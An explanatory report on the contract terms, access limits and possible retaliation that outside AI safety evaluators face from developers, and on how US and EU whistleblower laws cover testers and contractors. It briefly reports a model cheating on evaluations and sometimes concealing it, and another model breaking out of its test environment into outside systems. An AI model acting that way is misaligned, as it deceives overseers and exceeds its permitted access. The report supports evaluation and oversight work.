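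Anthropic could also replace METR without giving up outside evaluation. It already works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could keep it while changing evaluators. But Anthropic has named METR so publicly that it would have to expect questions if it stopped using METR.

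### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

In September Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They received less than he had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

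The table compares the published terms of the three arrangements that have the most detail.

| Arrangement | Length | What the developer can remove from the report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess |
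| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request; all results on internal-only models | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains the most direct protection for a critical evaluator. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

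These terms are better than those of a few months earlier. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

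The new clause would still be difficult to enforce by itself. Much of what Apollo sees inside OpenAI is likely to be confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality as its reason for a redaction. The word "simply" also seems to limit the clause to redactions that have no reason other than the unfavourable finding. A contributing-factor test would forbid any redaction in which the finding played a part. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions may protect it better, because Apollo can use that right without proving OpenAI's motive.

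The clause also covers only the report, so OpenAI could leave every unfavourable sentence in place and then decline to work with Apollo again.

The timing could matter to Transluce as much as the wording. Six weeks from early December is mid-January 2027, and the fuller assessment is intended for early 2027. Because OpenAI has a right to see the report before publication, it may know what Transluce has found before it commits to that assessment. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI arranged the dates for this purpose, and a developer needs some time to check a report for secrets. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay can protect users from attackers, but it also lengthens the evaluator's wait for two decisions from the same company.

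Transluce has the right to take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which lets it bypass managers it may have criticised. Labenz, by contrast, had to find a board member through friends. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's staff can't hide an embarrassing result from the committee by marking it confidential. Transluce's published terms don't say whether OpenAI can end the pilot early.

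METR's work at OpenAI consists of one assessment of a large training run and a second assessment to which the two have agreed only preliminarily. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access. Goodfire's position is closer to a supplier's. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI would lose help it evidently values if it dropped Goodfire, so Goodfire has more bargaining power than a pure critic would have.

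### Employees who talk to evaluators

A developer can also weaken an evaluator by making the developer's own employees afraid to talk. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers see what they are missing. Without candid sources, even an evaluator working inside the developer's offices may not know which documents to ask for.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an internal investigation had found the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the researchers replied that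 working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

These accounts are compatible, because someone whose job includes working with evaluators could still send them a document that company rules barred from being shared outside. It would help to know what the researchers shared, who authorised the contact, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by less critical colleagues. Whatever the answers, other employees saw three people lose their jobs in a dispute about outside evaluators, and some will now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

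OpenAI controls these conversations more formally in its embedded assessments. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

An approved list helps the employees on it, because they know the company has authorised the conversation. The three dismissed researchers apparently thought the company had authorised theirs. But an employee who isn't on the list can't raise a worry with Apollo in confidence, and may be the one with the most to report.

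Apollo also can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from an evaluator reporting rumours as fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It would have to be careful, because when only a few approved people know about a subject, even a short description of the unconfirmed statement could reveal who made it.

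### Has a developer dropped an evaluator for criticism?

In at least one publicly documented case, an evaluator kept its access after criticising a model. In June 2026 METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. Five months later OpenAI chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

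That is evidence against the idea that any unflattering result leads to exclusion, but even under such a policy, METR was unlikely to be the first evaluator excluded. It is one of the best-known evaluators, so dropping it would have attracted attention, and OpenAI was under pressure to honour Altman's promise. The June report was also far from hostile. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the bad behaviour and shared the incidents, and it did not think the model reached OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. A harder test would be whether OpenAI invited back a small organisation that had concluded the company should not release the model.

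A lack of publicly known exclusions would not settle whether developers retaliate this way either. If developers regularly and openly dropped their critics, somebody would probably have complained by now, especially an evaluator with the money and reputation to survive the loss. But a dropped evaluator may have signed a contract with confidential terms, may stay quiet in the hope of returning, or may not know why the developer chose someone else. And if evaluators soften their reports to avoid exclusion, developers will have few harsh reports to punish, so there could be no reprisals even if developers would not tolerate criticism.

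A developer could also keep inviting a critical evaluator but give it less to examine. This is harder to recognise as a reprisal than exclusion, because the evaluator's name still appears in the announcement and the developer can cite security or limited staff time. To recognise it, outsiders would need to compare what the evaluator received with what it received in earlier rounds and with what less critical competitors received.

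Developers could make exclusion easier to detect by publishing, for each major release, which organisations they invited to evaluate it, which ones declined, and what access each received. After several releases, outsiders could check whether evaluators that had been critical were invited back less often than others. The numbers would be small, and a critic might have been left out for poor work, but the list would at least show when an organisation was no longer invited.

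Apollo may soon provide a harder case than METR's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo made this complaint during the pilot, before publishing either of its two planned reports. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI set the limits to punish Apollo for earlier work. OpenAI will have to decide in 2027 whether to invite Apollo back, and Apollo will have to decide whether to accept similar terms. If Apollo is missing from the next group of assessors, the public will need to know whether OpenAI chose not to invite it or Apollo declined.

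## Which people and which reprisals whistleblower laws cover

If OpenAI left Apollo out of its next group of assessors because Apollo had complained, many people would call that retaliation, but it might still be lawful. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has tended to legislate one industry at a time, and Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these laws needs a yes to four questions:

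1. Does the law protect someone in this position?
2. Does it bind the company or person responsible for the reprisal?
3. Does it protect this report, given its subject and who received it?
4. Does it forbid this kind of reprisal?

The claim fails if the answer to any of these questions is no, however strong the evidence of motive. A fired employee can usually answer yes to the first, second and fourth questions without much trouble, but an outsider's claim can fail on any of them.

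During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) ask whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told the government. They conclude that the answer is unclear, because private-sector protections mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a model may be dangerous without anyone breaking a law. Someone the developer did not employ would face that problem and several others if they gave the same warning.

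### American laws already in force

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Section 806 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, a breach of securities rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. It binds companies that are listed or file reports with the securities regulator, along with their officers, contractors, subcontractors and agents. The Labor Department at first read the law narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary, and in 2010 Congress amended the law to include subsidiaries.

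The Supreme Court extended the protection to contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), by six votes to three. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that ran Fidelity's mutual funds, which were public companies with no staff of their own. Both said their employers had retaliated after they raised concerns about the funds. The firms argued unsuccessfully that the law protected only a public company's own employees.

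After *Lawson*, an American employee of a vendor that serves Meta or Google's parent company, both listed companies, could sue the vendor for retaliation. The case did not establish that they could sue the client. A Labor Department regulation helps a little by counting as an employee anyone whose employment a covered company could affect. But the worker's report must still concern fraud or securities rules. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by whistleblower lawyers, says the disclosure must implicate something like securities or shareholder fraud. A warning that a model might escape would qualify only if, for example, the company was also misleading investors about the danger.

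Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients who report waste or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract or grant, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The conduct they report need not be a crime, so a warning about the Hugging Face incident might well qualify. The law is an exception to the general pattern that Sayidali and colleagues describe, and it could matter a good deal as AI companies sell more to the government. Employees must report to one of the recipients the law lists, which include Congress, an inspector general, the official overseeing the contract, and anyone at the contractor responsible for dealing with misconduct.

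Section 4712 is mainly useful against the person's own employer. A university researcher, for example, may have protection from the university because it receives federal grants, but an AI developer would be the one closing their API account. The section also limits reprisals made at a client's request. A federal contractor generally can't excuse a reprisal by showing that a government official requested it. Workers at AI developers' vendors also face removal at a client's request, but no equivalent rule covers those vendors.

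A parallel law covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, which would replace "employee" with "protected individual" in that law, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026). A related bill would make the same change to section 4712, according to the site's summary.

The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, protects "any employee, contractor, or agent" who tries to stop such fraud. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency by falsely certifying that it had run safety tests, a paid red-teamer who had tried to stop the sale would have a good argument for protection. The Act's anti-retaliation clause doesn't limit who can receive a report, and it no longer specifies who can be sued, because Congress removed its reference to the employer in 2009. But it still forbids discrimination only in the "terms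 and conditions of employment", which is hard to apply to a contractor and harder to apply to an unpaid tester.

A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), is far broader on three of the four questions. It applies to anyone who knowingly and with intent to retaliate takes "any action harmful to any person" because that person gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. It expressly includes interference with someone's livelihood. Cancelling a contract or closing an account would fit those words, even if the victim never worked for the company.

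The report must be truthful, so an honest but mistaken report does not qualify, and it must concern an actual or possible federal offence. It must also go to a federal law enforcement officer, which excludes reports to newspapers, state regulators and ordinary members of Congress. Gitau and colleagues observe that most whistleblowing does not meet these conditions. Only federal prosecutors, not the victim, can bring the charge.

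Of these laws, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals most directly with AI safety but does the least for outsiders. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who did such work, but SB 53 does not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

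SB 53 also protects reports of danger only if the risk is "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It separately protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk, although Sayidali and colleagues describe reports of catastrophic danger as the only safety disclosures the law protects. Reporting a violation is easier for an employee than reporting a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't protect outsiders who do either.

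### The European directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive comes much closer to describing outside contractors, testers and evaluators. Article 4 protects people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context", including the self-employed, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues who might face retaliation for someone else's report, and organisations that the reporting person owns or works for.

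Article 19 of the directive prohibits "any form of retaliation". Its examples include loss of business, blacklisting through a formal or informal agreement across an industry, and early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services. A developer that cancelled a vendor's contract because the vendor's staff had reported a breach would fit the last example. The list mentions non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts, but since these are only examples, letting a service contract lapse for the same reason could still count, probably as loss of business.

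An account suspension is harder to classify. A paid API account is a contract for services, so closing it early fits the list. But a researcher with an ordinary account may have no working relationship with the developer and may know only what any customer could discover, so it is doubtful that this counts as a work-related context.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of the act itself. Someone who reports a danger that breaks none of these rules may not be protected. Protection also depends on the national laws that implement the directive, which differ in their details.

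### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for people in AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee the same day. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still listed that referral as the latest action.

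On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted a whistleblower amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that it had been filed but the Senate had not taken it up. The defence bill then failed to reach the Senate floor on a vote of 50 to 46. In September POGO, a watchdog group, expected that negotiators from the two chambers might work from the Senate committee's text instead. In that case, the negotiators would have to add the amendment themselves, and there is no public sign that they have.

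S. 1792 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Its supporters could reintroduce it, but it would compete with more proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer and much broader ones for regulating advanced models.

S. 1792 covers workers who are not employees better than Sarbanes-Oxley does. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) describes the bill as a measure for "current and former AI employees", but the bill's text also covers current and former independent contractors, such as a red-teamer whom OpenAI paid by the hour.

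The bill's definition of an employer excludes many more people. It defines an employer as someone who pays "any compensation" to a covered individual in exchange for work, which most naturally means the company that pays the whistleblower. A contractor who works through Outlier could therefore bring a claim against the platform, but probably not against the developer whose model they were training. Likewise, if a developer told a vendor to take an employee off a project for speaking up, and the vendor complied, the employee's claim would be against the vendor.

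The bill protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI, and reports of violations of federal law connected with AI. The third and broadest category covers reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In each case, the person only needs to have reasonably believed that the problem existed.

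Gitau and colleagues object to the words about an appropriate response because, they argue, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, while a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however feeble. The reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem, because a whistleblower could be wrong about the response and still be protected. But the wording disadvantages outsiders more than employees. A tester like Labenz, whom OpenAI's staff would not tell about their safety plans, can see the danger but may have little basis for a belief about the response.

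A report that a developer has broken only a state law, such as SB 53, would not count as a report of an AI violation. This gap is odd because states have passed most of the American rules on AI safety.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress. Inside the firm, it protects reports to a supervisor or to someone the whistleblower reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct. A board member might qualify as the latter, but the bill requires that person to be "working for the employer", and a company could argue that an outside director oversees it without working for it.

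The bill forbids direct and indirect reprisals, from discharge to blacklisting, and other discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment or of a contractor's work. Ending a paid red-teamer's contract early would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether failing to offer another contract would. The bill mentions "post-employment" conditions for employees but has no matching phrase for contractors, whose protection relates to the work they provide. A red-teamer who wasn't rehired would probably have to argue that this was blacklisting. The bill doesn't define that word, so a company could answer that it means a list shared between firms, not one manager's decision to hire somebody else.

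### Four people the bill might not protect

Unpaid testers have the most obvious problem. Even if a court accepted that they were independent contractors, there would be no employer to hold responsible, because nobody pays them. A lawyer might argue that early access to a valuable model is compensation, and "any compensation" is broad enough to make this worth trying. Free credits would make a better argument, but an unpaid tester like Labenz would still be relying on a generous reading of the word "pays".

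If a court treated the prize in OpenAI's biology bounty as payment for work, the winner might be protected, but entrants who failed would not be, even if they had done more testing. The bill's sponsors probably didn't intend this.

A researcher with an API account is in an even weaker position, because they pay the developer instead of being paid by it. Southen's findings about Midjourney might have counted as an AI violation if he had reported them to a regulator, since copyright infringement can violate federal law. But he was a customer, and suspending a customer's account does not change anyone's terms and conditions of work. If a researcher works at a university, the bill would restrain the university but would not stop the developer from closing the account.

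The third person is an evaluator's employee. In an analysis that the AI Whistleblower Initiative published in July 2026, Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill does not cover these researchers when their concern is about the developer, because they have no contract with the developer. They might learn that a developer had reported test results selectively, misled a regulator, or released a system despite signs of substantial risk.

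Gitau and colleagues are probably right about the bill, though its text could be read more broadly. It provides that "no employer" may retaliate against "a covered individual", without stating that the individual must work for that employer. OpenAI is an employer and a METR researcher is an employee, so the bill could be read to protect the researcher from retaliation by OpenAI. *Lawson* involved a similar ambiguity about whose employees Sarbanes-Oxley protected, and the court adopted the broader reading. But the bill's prohibition and remedies mostly concern terms of employment and reinstatement, and OpenAI doesn't set METR's terms of employment and couldn't reinstate someone in a METR job. An evaluator deciding now whether to speak up could not safely rely on the broader reading.

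Even on the broader reading, the bill protects internal reports only if they are made at "the employer of the covered individual". It would therefore protect a METR researcher who reported a concern to METR's managers, but not one who reported it to OpenAI's safety team. This is a serious gap because telling the developer about a flaw is normally the most useful thing an evaluator can do. The bill also protects only individuals, so METR or Apollo could not bring a claim in its own name for a lost engagement.

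The bill does not protect a worker for speaking to a newspaper, even if they are an ordinary employee of the company that retaliates, because reporters are not among the recipients it lists. It prevents a contract from waiving the rights it grants, but it grants no right to talk to the press, so a non-disclosure agreement could still apply to the interview. If someone told both a regulator and a journalist, the bill would protect only the disclosure to the regulator, and the employer could say that it had acted because of the interview.

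Federal employees in the United States already have some protection when they disclose information directly to the public, so Gitau and colleagues go too far in calling it unprecedented there to let employees do this. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. The European directive also protects public disclosure under certain conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or there is an imminent danger to the public. Sama's annotators might have struggled to meet those conditions, since they are not known to have gone to a regulator first, and the drafters were mainly thinking of emergencies other than invasions of privacy.

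### The five positions compared

The table below assumes that the person works in the United States (or, for the directive, in the EU), that they made the right kind of report to the right recipient, and that the developer then cut them off because of it. The entries cover claims against the developer, not against a vendor or other employer. They are interpretations of each law's text, since no court appears to have decided a case like this about AI. Each "no" comes with the question on which the claim fails.

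| Law | What the report must concern | Vendor's employee | Individual paid contractor | Unpaid tester | Researcher with an API account | Evaluator's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Fraud or securities rules | Doubtful | No: person | No: person | No: person | Doubtful |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Federal contracts and grants, or a danger to the public | Doubtful | No: person | No: person | No: defendant | Doubtful |
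| False Claims Act | Fraud against the government | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful | No: person | Doubtful |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | A federal offence | Yes, if prosecutors act | Yes, if prosecutors act | Yes, if prosecutors act | Yes, if prosecutors act | Yes, if prosecutors act |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | No: person | No: person | No: person | No: person | No: person |
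| EU directive | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Probably |
| S. 1792 (not yet law) | AI security lapses, federal violations, or a poor response to danger | No: defendant | Yes, if the developer pays them | No: defendant | No: defendant | No: defendant, on the likelier reading |

Employees of vendors and evaluation organisations have better prospects against their own employers. S. 1792 would protect them if their employer dismissed them for a qualifying report, but it would not help if the developer stopped working with the whole organisation.

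### Workers outside the United States and Europe

Much of the work on these models is done in countries these laws weren't written for. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. S. 1792 contains nothing about work abroad, so an annotator in Nairobi would probably have no claim under it, even against the vendor that paid them. The European directive doesn't expressly limit protection to people working in the EU, but a worker in Kenya would need a national law and a court willing to apply it to them.

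The criminal law is again the exception, because Congress expressly made section 1513 apply outside the United States. If an annotator in Nairobi gave the FBI truthful information about a federal offence and an American developer took away their work in retaliation, prosecutors could in principle bring a case. Section 1513 does not protect disclosures to the press, such as those Sama's annotators made to two Swedish newspapers.

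## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

If Congress passed S. 1792 and a developer then dropped a paid red-teamer who had reported a danger to a federal regulator, the law would cover the red-teamer, the developer and the report. The red-teamer would still have to prove that the report contributed to the loss of work, and a court would have to find a useful remedy.

### What each side has to prove

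The U.S. Senate bill takes its burdens of proof from a law passed in 2000 to protect airline workers. The whistleblower must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the adverse action. The company can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the criminal one.

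Gitau and colleagues call this arrangement best practice. Sarbanes-Oxley also uses it, and the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that whistleblowers suing under that law do not have to prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, said UBS had dismissed him for complaining about pressure to slant his reports. After *Murray*, a company that drops a critic purely to protect itself can lose, even if nobody there felt any ill will toward the critic.

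Retaliation is easier to prove under the EU's whistleblower directive than under the three American laws discussed here. If a claimant shows under the directive that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report led to the harm, and the company has to justify what it did. Section 4712, the American law on federal contractors, lets a claimant establish that connection by showing that the decision-maker knew about the report and acted soon afterwards. Many federal courts require more under the False Claims Act and make the claimant prove that the harm would not have happened without the disclosure. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which covers the widest range of people, prosecutors must prove intent to retaliate beyond reasonable doubt.

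### Testing the developer's explanation

The company must show that it would have done the same thing if the whistleblower had said nothing. Showing that it had the right to act isn't enough. This matters most when the whistleblower broke a rule. Southen, for example, used Midjourney to produce close copies of copyrighted images. If a whistleblower law had protected him, Midjourney would have had to show that it would also have suspended a user who made the same images and kept quiet about them.

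After a critic sues, a developer might also search the critic's old prompts and find a breach it didn't know about when it closed the account. That breach can't have been the reason for the closure. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that misconduct discovered later does not defeat a claim, but usually rules out reinstatement and ends back pay at the date of discovery. Christine McKennon had copied confidential documents, as whistleblowers often do.

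A developer's claim that it acted because of a breach of confidentiality is the hardest explanation to judge, because the report may itself be the breach. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and a developer could argue that disclosing trade secrets is unlawful. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly counters that argument by giving immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover someone who warns of a danger but doesn't suspect a violation of law.

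Sometimes a person makes two disclosures, and the law protects only one. If a law had protected only Labenz's conversation with the OpenAI board member, OpenAI could have argued that it would have removed him anyway for talking to friends. To win on that defence, it would have needed evidence of how it treated other testers who talked.

Complaints about quality are easier to check, because a dissatisfied client usually has records of the problems. Meta would struggle to meet the clear-and-convincing standard if it could not produce a failed audit or a warning to Sama from before the newspapers' story. A budget cut is a persuasive reason if it ended a whole programme, but much less so if it removed one critic and saved a few thousand dollars. Security reasons are harder for the claimant to challenge, because a developer may refuse to explain what it detected for fear of helping attackers.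 A judge can order the developer to show the evidence to the claimant's lawyers in strict confidence, but the tester who could best interpret the logs may never see them.

### What a missing invitation is worth as evidence

A simple calculation shows how little one missing invitation proves. Suppose that a fair developer re-invites half of its testers and a retaliating developer never re-invites a critic. An outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular developer retaliates, which is odds of 1 to 4. The developer then fails to re-invite a critic. This was certain to happen if the developer retaliates and had a 50% chance of happening if it doesn't, so the odds double:

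odds after = odds before × (1 ÷ 0.5) = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33%, so the outsider should be more suspicious than before but still think retaliation is the less likely explanation.

A missing invitation is stronger evidence of retaliation when the developer re-invites testers more often, but critics usually don't know how often it does. If a fair developer re-invites only one tester in ten, a missing invitation raises the suspected probability of retaliation from 20% to just 22%, compared with 71% if it re-invites nine in ten.

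Several critics together have much stronger evidence than one, because each critic the developer leaves out doubles the odds of retaliation. The probability rises to 50% if the developer leaves out two, 89% if it leaves out five, and 99.6% (odds of 256 to 1) if it leaves out ten.

But that figure assumes that a fair developer would have decided on each of the ten critics separately. It might instead have replaced the whole group to get new perspectives, or needed biologists for a round when all ten critics were chemists. If there is a 10% chance that a fair developer would have left out all ten for a reason like these, the overall chance that it would leave them out rises from about one in a thousand to slightly over 10%, and the probability of retaliation falls from 99.6% to 71%.

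Records of the whole round could settle this question. If they show that the developer re-invited about half of the testers who had not criticised it, it did not replace everyone, and the absence of all ten critics becomes very suspicious again. No single tester can make that comparison, so pooled selection records are more useful than further detail about any one person's treatment.

The burden of proof matters even if the developer admits that it never re-invites critics, because a fair selection would still have left out half of them. A critic who must prove that they would otherwise have been invited loses, because an even chance is not "more likely than not". Under the contributing-factor test, the developer must prove that it would have left the critic out anyway, and an even chance is not enough to prove that either.

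### When a contract runs out

*Touchstone Television Productions v. Superior Court* (2012), a California case, shows why a non-renewal is harder to challenge than a termination. Nicollette Sheridan acted in *Desperate Housewives* under a contract that Touchstone could renew each season. She alleged that the show's creator, Marc Cherry, hit her on the head in September 2008, and that Touchstone dropped her for complaining about it. Touchstone paid her for the season but did not renew her contract, and the writers killed off her character. Cherry said the studio had approved the character's death months before the alleged blow.

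Sheridan sued for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim that California's courts developed for employees whose dismissal goes against an important public interest. The appeal court ruled that she could not use it because Touchstone had declined an option to renew her contract, which did not count as terminating her.

However, the court allowed Sheridan to add a claim under California's Labor Code, which forbids employers to discharge workers for complaining about unsafe conditions, or to discriminate against them "in any other manner" in the terms and conditions of employment. She could claim that Touchstone had not renewed her contract because of her complaints, but she would have to prove that it would have renewed if she hadn't complained.

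S. 1792 contains similar wording, so a paid red-teamer could argue that it also covers a refusal to renew. But Sheridan was an employee whose contract already provided for further seasons. A red-teamer whose agreement ends after 40 hours, with no option to extend it, would find it harder to show that there was anything to renew. The wrongful termination claim would not help either, since another California appeal court refused to allow an independent contractor to bring one in *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997).

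Non-renewal can also make deadlines hard to meet. Under S. 1792, a whistleblower must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline law whose procedure the bill borrows allows 90 days from the violation. The bill's longer limits, six years from the reprisal or three years from learning the important facts, apply to any later lawsuit. A tester who learns after six months that the developer held another round without them might have missed the deadline to complain, unless the department grants an exception.

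### Contract and tort claims

People whom no whistleblower law protects can try suing under contract law. American courts read a duty of good faith into most contracts, which prevents one party from cheating the other out of what the contract promised. In California, home to most of the large American developers, this duty can't override an express term. A developer with a clear right to end a contract without giving a reason can therefore usually do so even in retaliation. The duty is more useful when the developer withholds something the outsider has already earned or bought, such as a bounty or prepaid credits.

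A vendor's employee might instead sue the developer for interfering with their job, a claim meant for cases where an outsider disrupts a contract. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court ruled that when either party could end the contract at will, the claimant must show that the outsider did something independently wrongful, meaning that another law already forbids it. Stopping purchases from a vendor isn't wrongful in itself. If no whistleblower statute covers the employee, the developer may have broken no law unless it lied about the employee or threatened someone.

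### Arbitration and claims across borders

A contract can also keep a dispute out of court. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that employers may require workers to bring their claims individually in private arbitration. An arbitrator can award damages but usually orders the parties to hand over fewer documents than a court would. Ten critics might each have to bring a separate case, with a 33% suspicion of retaliation and no access to the selection records that would link their cases.

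S. 1792 would prevent developers from forcing claims under the bill into arbitration. Sarbanes-Oxley, section 4712 and the EU directive already do the same for their own claims. None of these would stop a developer from insisting on arbitration of an ordinary contract claim.

For workers in other countries, winning in a local court may not be enough. The former moderators in Kenya have established that they can sue Meta there. If they won damages and Meta did not pay, they could ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. It generally would if the foreign court was fair and had authority over the company. But the state's law on foreign judgments covers only money, so it would not oblige a Californian developer to obey a Nairobi court's order to restore an account.

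Foreign claimants also need evidence that is in the United States. A federal law, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets a US judge order a person or company in the country to hand over documents for use in a foreign case. The annotators who lost their jobs at Sama in April could use it to seek Meta's internal messages about the contract, which would show more about motive than anything now public. The judge may refuse, and is more likely to if Meta is already a party to the foreign case and the foreign court can order it to produce the messages.

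### What a successful claimant would receive

Suppose a developer retaliates against a red-teamer by cancelling a 40-hour engagement at $100 an hour, roughly the rate received by most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed. The lost pay is $4,000, which S. 1792 would double to $8,000, plus interest. An unpaid tester who did the same work and lost the same access would have no lost pay to double.

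The bill also provides for compensatory damages and legal costs. For most outsiders, legal costs would matter more than back pay, since few lawyers would take an $8,000 case for a share of the award. Compensatory damages might cover harm to a tester's reputation, but early access to a model and invitations the tester might have received later are hard to value in money.

Such small sums would not deter a large company. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of an organisation's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion could face a penalty of up to $50 million, over 6,000 times the red-teamer's doubled back pay. If the bill covered unpaid testers, the penalty could deter reprisals even against them, though it would not compensate them.

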